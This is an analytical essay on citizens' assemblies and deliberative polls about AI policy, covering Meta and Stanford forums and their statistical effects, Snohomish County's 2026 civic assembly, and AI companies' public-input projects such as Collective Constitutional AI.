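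Summarizers save even more labor. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tested a process in which many people answer questions online and software looks for statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, turned these points of consensus into draft policy clauses, which experts and the public revised before a final vote. The revision matters because a summary can easily omit a condition. If members say that a city may use AI in benefit decisions only when an official can overrule it, a summarizer might report that they support AI "with human involvement", which would also describe a system that an official watches but cannot overrule.

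Meta's AI staff are working with Stanford on tools to summarize the themes of discussions as they happen, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. A company that supplies the summarizer for a debate about its own products has a conflict of interest, even if the tool works well. The organizers could check the summary against one from another developer's model, link each sentence to the remarks behind it, and ask members to correct the summary before anyone else sees it.

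Some researchers go further and simulate the whole discussion, with a language model playing every member. This is cheap and takes minutes, which makes it useful for training facilitators or finding gaps in a briefing, but it does not replace real members. A thousand simulated citizens from one model share its errors, so adding more makes the result look more precise without making it more accurate. Organizers could check a simulation against a real mini-public, but they have the fewest real discussions for comparison on new questions about AI. A simulated nurse also has no job at stake and has not agreed to anything, whereas a mini-public draws part of its authority from members who will live with the decision and who have heard the arguments and answered for themselves.

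### How to calculate an effect

People change their minds for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a news story or seeing the same question twice. Organizers therefore recruit a control group of comparable people who answer the same surveys but do not take part in the discussion.

Suppose support for licensing AI developers rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 51% to 54% among controls. Participants moved 12 points, but some of that shift would probably have happened anyway, because the controls moved 3 points. The estimated effect, called a difference in differences, is (62 − 50) − (54 − 51) = 9 points. The method allows the two groups to start from different levels, but assumes that without the event they would have moved by the same amount.

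Results from Meta's 2023 forum show how much the subtraction can matter. Participants and controls rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support):

| Country and proposal | Change, participants | Change, controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: use past conversations without informing the user | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| United States: same proposal | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
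| Spain: use past conversations if users are informed and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| Germany: rely mainly on sources from the user's national organizations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
| Germany: make chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user | −0.69 | −0.50 | −0.19 |

In the last row, German participants turned sharply against the proposal, but so did the controls, who had no discussion, and the difference between the two groups is too small to distinguish from chance. The row above is also odd because over half of the effect comes from a fall among the controls. Across 36 proposals and four countries, Chang and colleagues found 30 statistically significant effects out of 144. Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% threshold, so the forum clearly changed some opinions, but a few of the 30 effects are probably due to chance.

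Low attendance weakens the comparison between participants and controls. YouGov, a polling company, interviewed 16,344 people from its volunteer panels, and 5,476 said they were interested in the forum. The organizers invited 3,974 of them and used the other 1,502 as controls. Only 1,545 of those invited (39%) took part, while 1,108 of the controls (74%) completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than answering a questionnaire, so the participants may have been unusually curious about AI or open to persuasion. In Germany, participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, although the gaps were mostly small.

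The organizers could have addressed this by sending the second survey to everyone they invited, including those who stayed away. If support rose 3.5 points more among the people invited than among the controls, and 39% of those invited attended, the effect on attendees would be 3.5/0.39, or about 9 points. This assumes that the organizers assigned people to the two groups at random and that an invitation alone changed nobody's mind.

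With small samples, a comparison with a control group can reliably detect only large effects. In October 2025, Stanford held a poll on Colorado's AI Act, which regulated software that makes or informs decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* gives 202 participants and 273 controls for the national sample, but only 52 and 67 for Colorado. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the margin of error of the effect is roughly 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*₁ + 0.25/*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between people's answers before and after. That is about 9 points nationally and 18 in Colorado. The 9-point effect in the invented example would be borderline in the national sample and indistinguishable from chance in Colorado. The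 true effect in Colorado would need to be about 26 points for the poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Even that is optimistic, because members of the same group influence one another. If answers within groups of ten have a correlation of even 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, and the 52 Coloradans provide about as much information as 36 independent people. Colorado has also replaced the act that the poll asked about with a narrower law focused on transparency, weeks before the act was due to take effect, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

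### What participants concluded about AI

Participants in Meta's 2023 forum became more positive about AI but stricter about consent in all four countries. The share who saw AI's impact as positive rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. Opposition to chatbots using past conversations without informing the user rose from 36% to 52% in the United States and from 43% to 57% in Brazil. At least 78% in every country supported chatbots using past conversations if users were informed and could delete their history. More than 70% in every country wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance. Some early preferences weakened after discussion. For example, a third of American participants initially wanted chatbots to identify themselves as bots in every answer, but 19% did afterward. Views generally converged between participants who had used chatbots and those who had not.

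In the 2024 forum, people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey were asked similar questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) adds 1,033 controls. Both Stanford reports treat the countries as separate deliberations, so a pooled average would not describe any actual public. The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 8 to 12 percentage points in four countries, but only from 62.7% to 63.8% in South Africa.

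Participants considered nineteen proposals. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that they wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembers their behavior, and that they were less comfortable with agents completing tasks in ways they could not see. Meta's summary includes these conditions but opens by claiming that the public in these regions "supports a vision for personalized AI", and later refers to "personal superintelligence". Both accounts are defensible, but they leave different impressions. The organizers should therefore publish every question and result, and someone other than the convener should write the first summary.

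In November 2025, six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal) took part in an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing, and some of the reviewers again served as experts, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, though less so if a person had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing, for example from a user's location or language, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Stanford announced a larger forum for later in 2026, but the lab's summer program, *Understanding AI Adoption*, listed only the 2025 forum among its past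 industry-wide events, and no results from a second have appeared.

Meta held its forum on AI glasses and other wearables in the same month, with 550 people from the same two countries, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. Among the Americans, support for recording only when the wearer directs it rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, while support for having no rules in public places fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. The American report shows that participants and the control group were similar at the start, but it does not subtract the control group's later changes, so discussion may not have caused all of these shifts.

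Some of the percentages also make the shift in opinion look larger than it was. Support for letting governments decide how people use AI glasses in public rose from 31.6% to 38.9%, but the average rating barely changed. The share answering "don't know" fell from 10.6% to 3.2%, so much of the rise may have come from undecided people forming an opinion rather than from anyone being persuaded to change theirs. Reports should give the average and the full spread of answers next to the headline percentage.

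The forums also suggest that such findings can go out of date quickly. Before the 2023 discussions, 49.8% of American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. In a different American sample, 38.2% thought so before the 2025 forum on wearables. Discussion raised that share to 47.2%, still below the earlier group's starting level.

### Did members reach a better view?

Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and colleagues used a Deliberative Poll with a control group to study AI in public services. Participants considered its use in deciding where to resettle refugees, in a program to move people from welfare into work, and in parole decisions. After learning about these uses, they were more supportive of AI overall. The researchers present this as experimental evidence for the link between knowledge and support that earlier surveys had found.

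The comparison with the control group is good evidence that the event increased support, but it does not show that knowledge was the cause. Participants also met other people, listened to experts and spent hours thinking about the subject. Organizers could separate the effect of reading the briefing from that of the rest of the event by adding a third group that only reads the briefing. If support rose by 3 points among controls, 8 among readers and 12 among full participants, reading would account for 5 points of the 9-point effect and the rest of the event for the other 4.

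A control group cannot detect a biased briefing either. If a briefing left out wrongful parole decisions, it would probably make people more supportive of AI, and subtracting the control group's change would confirm only that the event had changed their minds. Tests of knowledge have a similar weakness. In Meta's 2023 forum, the share of people who could say what a chatbot "hallucination" is (a confident but false answer) rose by 7 to 21 percentage points. But all the answers to the knowledge questions were in the briefing, so a better score shows that people absorbed it, not what it omitted. In the wearables forum, Americans learned new terms more easily than how the technology works. Only 13.4% could correctly identify the data used to train language models after the event, up from 12.0%. They probably understood enough to decide who may record a classroom, but that understanding would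 be a weak basis for judging a developer's safety tests.

Whether the new view is better depends partly on values, which no survey can settle. Organizers can still check whether members know the best argument against their position, give the same answer when the question is reworded, and hold the same view six months later. Views based on biased information could pass the last two tests, so organizers also need to test the briefing. They could have rival groups each write a version and assign participants to one at random. If support rises from 50% to 62% with one version and from 50% to 53% with the other, most of the 12-point rise depends on who wrote the briefing. Splitting the sample makes each estimate less precise, which is a smaller problem for a forum with 1,500 participants than for one with 52.

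## Turning recommendations into law, policy and model behavior

A mini-public's recommendations rarely have legal force. An elected council or a company's managers decide which ones to adopt, and the mini-public's members usually cannot make them explain a refusal.

### Snohomish County, 2026

Snohomish County, Washington, which has over 870,000 residents, held a civic assembly in May and June 2026 on how the county government should use AI. "Civic assembly" is a common American name for a citizens' assembly. The county council had backed the process by three votes to one in July 2025, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a nonprofit program, ran the assembly. Its director, Jillian Youngblood, says the subject came from local reporting on city officials who used ChatGPT to write speeches, policy documents and replies to constituents.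 However, The Herald dates that reporting to August, a month after the vote.

Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and recruited 40 people for the assembly, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 finished, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. This explains why New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the assembly 40 members, while *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, by the public radio station KNKX, gives it 29. Eight of the 11 people who dropped out did so before the opening session, when alternates could still have replaced them. Civic Genius balanced the group by age, gender, race and location, but the 29 who voted may not have been as balanced.

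Members received $500 each for about 40 hours of work. They questioned academics, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, and studied a list of the AI tools the county already used, including one that helps 911 operators decide what to ask. They acted out scenes, such as a caller trying to report a heart attack to an automated operator that was slow to understand. They then drafted proposals, edited them at their tables and voted anonymously by phone.

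A proposal needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. Among other things, the members recommended that the county:

- tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system, and disclose when staff use AI to answer their emails;
- leave final decisions to people, and have an employee check any algorithm's result that harms a resident, with a right of appeal;
- audit AI systems at intervals that depend on their risk;
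- give residents legal recourse if their data leaks;
- create a "human oversight board" of independent technical experts, community members and county employees.

The high threshold gave the council a list that almost everyone in the room could accept, but it removed one of the most contested proposals, which called for the county to use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job. The proposal received 79% support. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed. With 11 of the original 40 members missing, such a narrow result is weak evidence of what the full panel would have decided.

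A high threshold also favors mild wording. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution after weighing factors such as accuracy and accountability. Most officials would say they follow that rule. The recommendation on checking harmful decisions, which over 95% of members supported, is much easier to enforce because an auditor can see whether an employee reviewed them. The final report also listed several dozen proposals that received between 50% and 80% support, so the council can see where members were divided.

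Some members thought the charge was too narrow. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, told KNKX that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centers. She and a few others wrote recommendations about them in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach these as an appendix. Youngblood replied that the assembly had to concentrate on its question and on what the county directly controls. The question did concern the county's own use of AI, but the second reason is weaker, because counties control land use. On June 24, less than three weeks after the final vote, Snohomish County Council's *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* halted applications for data centers in unincorporated areas for six months. The ordinance shows that the council could act on the subject, but it does not mention the assembly, so it is not evidence that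 the members influenced the council.

No county employees spoke to the assembly. The county executive's office said it kept them away to protect the assembly's independence, though Councilmember Nate Nehring had recommended sending IT staff. The worry was reasonable, since employees might have defended their own tools. But members were writing rules for people they could not question about costs or daily work. Staff could have answered factual questions in public and left before members began drafting.

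Before the assembly met, The Herald reported that the council was expected to say which proposals it would carry out, which it would not, and why. Assembly members presented their report on July 8, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, and the council formally recognized their work. Councilmember Jared Mead had already said that he and his colleagues probably could not adopt everything. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that Mead would be disappointed if they filed the recommendations away. By early December, no report had appeared that the council had adopted any of the 35 recommendations. New America's announcement of a November discussion with both councilmembers mentions the assembly members' votes but no new county policy.

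Five months is a short time for a county to write an ordinance and hold hearings, but some recommendations need much less. The council could require a notice on the county's chatbots, for example, long before it had settled the powers and budget of an oversight board. If it published a timetable, residents could tell whether a decision was just slow or had been abandoned.

### Belgium and Ireland

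Belgium's federal government convened a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while Belgium held the six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty people chosen by lottery met over three weekends to discuss what they wanted from the EU's approach to AI. Negotiators had already agreed on the substance of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in December 2023, so the panel met too late to shape it. Belgium could still pass the panel's views to other governments and EU institutions, but it could not commit them to a response. If the panel had instead covered the narrower subject of how Belgian ministries use AI, the government would have been able to act on all of its recommendations.

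Ireland has not yet set up a citizens' assembly on AI, but a parliamentary committee has called for one twice. In December 2025, the committee on AI recommended an assembly on "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology", one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. It repeated the call in a second report on June 9, 2026. The committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, whose party Fine Gael is in government, said in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government must establish one. No government commitment has been reported.

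Ireland's earlier assemblies give the proposed AI assembly a better chance than it would have in most countries, but its subject is far too broad. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* gives the assembly's purpose as public dialogue and democratic input on AI policy and ethics, which commits no minister to any decision. The government could start by asking the assembly about a decision that ministers have to make anyway, such as when public services may use AI to assess people's claims.

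### What AI companies have done

AI companies have borrowed parts of the mini-public more often than the whole. The main examples differ in whether they used a lottery, whether participants talked with one another, and whether anything changed afterward:

| Project | Lottery | Discussion among participants | Change to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Varied by team | Varied by team | None directly |
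| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | No, a sample matched to the population | No, votes on written statements | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |
| Meta's forums, from 2023 | No, mainly survey panels | Yes | None publicly traced to a vote |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | No | No | Edits to the model specification |

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI models behave. Konya and colleagues, who had GPT-4 draft policy clauses, were one of the teams. Another, the Meaning Alignment Institute, tried to find the values behind people's opinions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman describe the procedure in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024):

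1. A chatbot showed each participant a difficult request, such as one from a girl asking for advice about an abortion, and asked how an AI model should respond.
2. It asked follow-up questions until it could describe what the participant thought mattered in that situation, and wrote this on a "values card" for the participant to approve.
3. Participants then read about people who had moved from one value to another and judged whether the change had made them wiser.
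4. Software combined these judgments into a map, in which the values that many participants considered wiser rose to the top.

The team tried this with 500 Americans, and 89% thought the result was fair even if their own value did not come out on top, which is encouraging for such a divisive subject. But the participants never argued with one another, and a language model wrote the cards, so a subtle change of meaning could spread through the whole map. The project produced a method and a set of values but did not change ChatGPT. OpenAI set up a team in 2024 to build on the ten projects.

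That work led to a survey of about 1,000 people, which OpenAI published in August 2025. Participants ranked several possible answers to sensitive requests and explained their choices. OpenAI then checked whether its model specification would favor the same answers. Where it did not, staff turned the disagreements into proposed edits and decided which to accept. They adopted some, mostly clarifications. They refused to allow political messages tailored to particular groups, because of the risk of mass targeting. They also postponed a change on erotic content for adults, saying they agreed with the aim but needed more work to do it safely.

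OpenAI deserves credit for publishing which of the public's preferences it refused to adopt, and why. But its survey gave participants no chance to hear arguments against their first reactions. Someone asked about tailored political messages, for example, might see only a useful writing tool until another participant described how a campaign could abuse it. OpenAI's staff debated this among themselves and overruled the public, when they could have presented the argument to participants and asked again.

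*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, used the public's views to train a model. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers kept statements that had support across different groups of voters, merged duplicates and rewrote the remaining statements as principles for choosing the better of two answers. The model then used these principles to criticize its own answers and to pick between pairs of them, and its choices guided further training.

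For comparison, the researchers trained a similar model on principles written by Anthropic's staff. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public's set had more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, including age, disability and race. The two models performed about equally well in mathematics and language understanding, and people who compared them found them similarly helpful and harmless. So public input need not make a model less capable. The lower bias is harder to explain because the two sets of principles differed in wording and emphasis as well as in who wrote them. Training a third model on staff principles rewritten in the style of the public's would help separate these causes.

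The experiment also had a small effect on a released product. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported adding a principle on disability rights that came from this research. Outsiders can rarely trace a public preference to a commercial model in this way. But Anthropic chose which principle to adopt, and the participants had no say in what it left out.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude. Landemore complains that the company wrote it without the public. Anthropic says it sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, which does not answer her complaint. Experts may improve such a document, but they cannot show what a wider public would accept, and the company's previous choices shaped the earlier versions of Claude.

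Meta's forums had the most discussion of any of these projects, but their effect on its products is hard to find. Participants in 2023 had opposed romantic chatbots, yet in August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. In late 2025, Meta began in most countries to use people's conversations with its AI to select advertisements, and it notified users but did not let them opt out. Participants had conditionally supported chatbots using past conversations, but that does not show whether they would have agreed to this use, which Meta could have asked them about through its forums.

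### Who keeps control

In *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects* (2024), Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr object that companies keep the power to choose the question and veto the answer. A company can ask how friendly a chatbot should be without asking whether to release it, then present the result as public approval of its plans.

Governments also limit what assemblies can decide and discuss. Snohomish's council retained its veto, and the assembly's facilitators kept members to their assigned task. But voters can remove a council, and residents can speak at its hearings and request its records. The public has no such powers over a company, and customers who dislike a rule on political content may have no better product to switch to.

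A company can give up some control without letting an assembly run its business. It could let an independent group write the assembly's charge, allow members to add a question, and accept recommendations by default unless its board publishes a refusal within 90 days. The public would not make the final decision, but the assembly would be harder to ignore. The companies' best reply to Malkin and Alnemr is that limited input can still improve a model, as the disability principle may have done. That is a good reason to run such projects, but it does not justify describing them as democratic control.

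### Why should everyone else accept the result?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different problem, which would remain even if conveners adopted every recommendation. She starts from the idea that citizens govern themselves only if they can influence the laws they live under and see reasons to accept them. A lottery may produce a group that resembles the population, but the members then learn and change their minds. If they end up disagreeing with most of the public, everyone else is asked to defer to people they did not choose and cannot remove. The members' initial resemblance to the population does not justify that deference, because their new opinions come from a process that other citizens did not go through.

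A Snohomish County resident who opposes all government use of AI could fairly ask why 29 neighbors should settle the matter. A fair chance of being drawn gives that resident a reason to accept the lottery, but not necessarily the opinions of the people it selects.

Defenders of mini-publics can reply that people often defer to others. Few voters read a whole bill, and many follow a party or newspaper they trust. A group of ordinary people with no election to win may be a better guide than either, especially if it publishes its reasons and any dissent. This argument is persuasive when the group advises and others remain free to disagree, but it does not justify giving the group the power to make law. Lafont herself sees a use for mini-publics that challenge officials and start a wider debate.

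Snohomish largely meets her objection because only elected councilmembers can pass new rules, and only after public hearings. The resident who opposes AI can still contest every recommendation. A company that writes an assembly's answer directly into its model specification has no comparable stage for objections. It could create one by publishing the proposed text and the members' reasons, inviting objections for a few weeks, and sending the most serious ones back to the members before it decides.

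### A public record of decisions

Both problems are easier to judge when the convener promises a response before the first meeting and then keeps a public record. The promise should name the person responsible and set a deadline. The record should give each recommendation in the members' own words, followed by the decision, the reason and the date. For an invented county, part of it might read:

| Recommendation | Decision | Reason | Date |
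|---|---|---|---|
| Tell residents at once when they are talking to an AI system | Accepted | The IT department can add notices by May | March 3 |
| Have an employee check every automated decision that harms a resident | Accepted in part | Staff will check benefit and permit decisions, but not parking fines | March 3 |
| Stop using any system that is wrong more than 5% of the time | Refused | Errors differ in seriousness; each system will have its own limit | April 14 |

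The last entry is based on a real argument in Snohomish, where one group proposed stopping any system with an error rate above 15% and others preferred a limit closer to 5%. When a refusal includes a reason, members can contest the reason. They could reply that the county should at least publish the separate limits, or that a 5% ceiling should apply until it does.

The number of accepted recommendations can overstate how much a convener has agreed to change. Suppose it accepts 28 of 35 recommendations, or 80%, but 20 of the 28 describe things it already does. It has accepted only 8 of the 15 that would require a change, or 53%. The convener should therefore mark existing practice separately in its record, and update the record when a promised change takes effect or is dropped.

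AI companies need one more column because a new sentence in a model specification may not change what the model does. Before adding a rule, a company could collect a few hundred requests to which it applies and record how often the current model follows the rule, then repeat the test after training. If compliance rises from 60% to 90%, the recommendation has probably had an effect, though a newer model may have improved for other reasons. Training a small model with and without the new rule, much as in Collective Constitutional AI, would give a fairer comparison.
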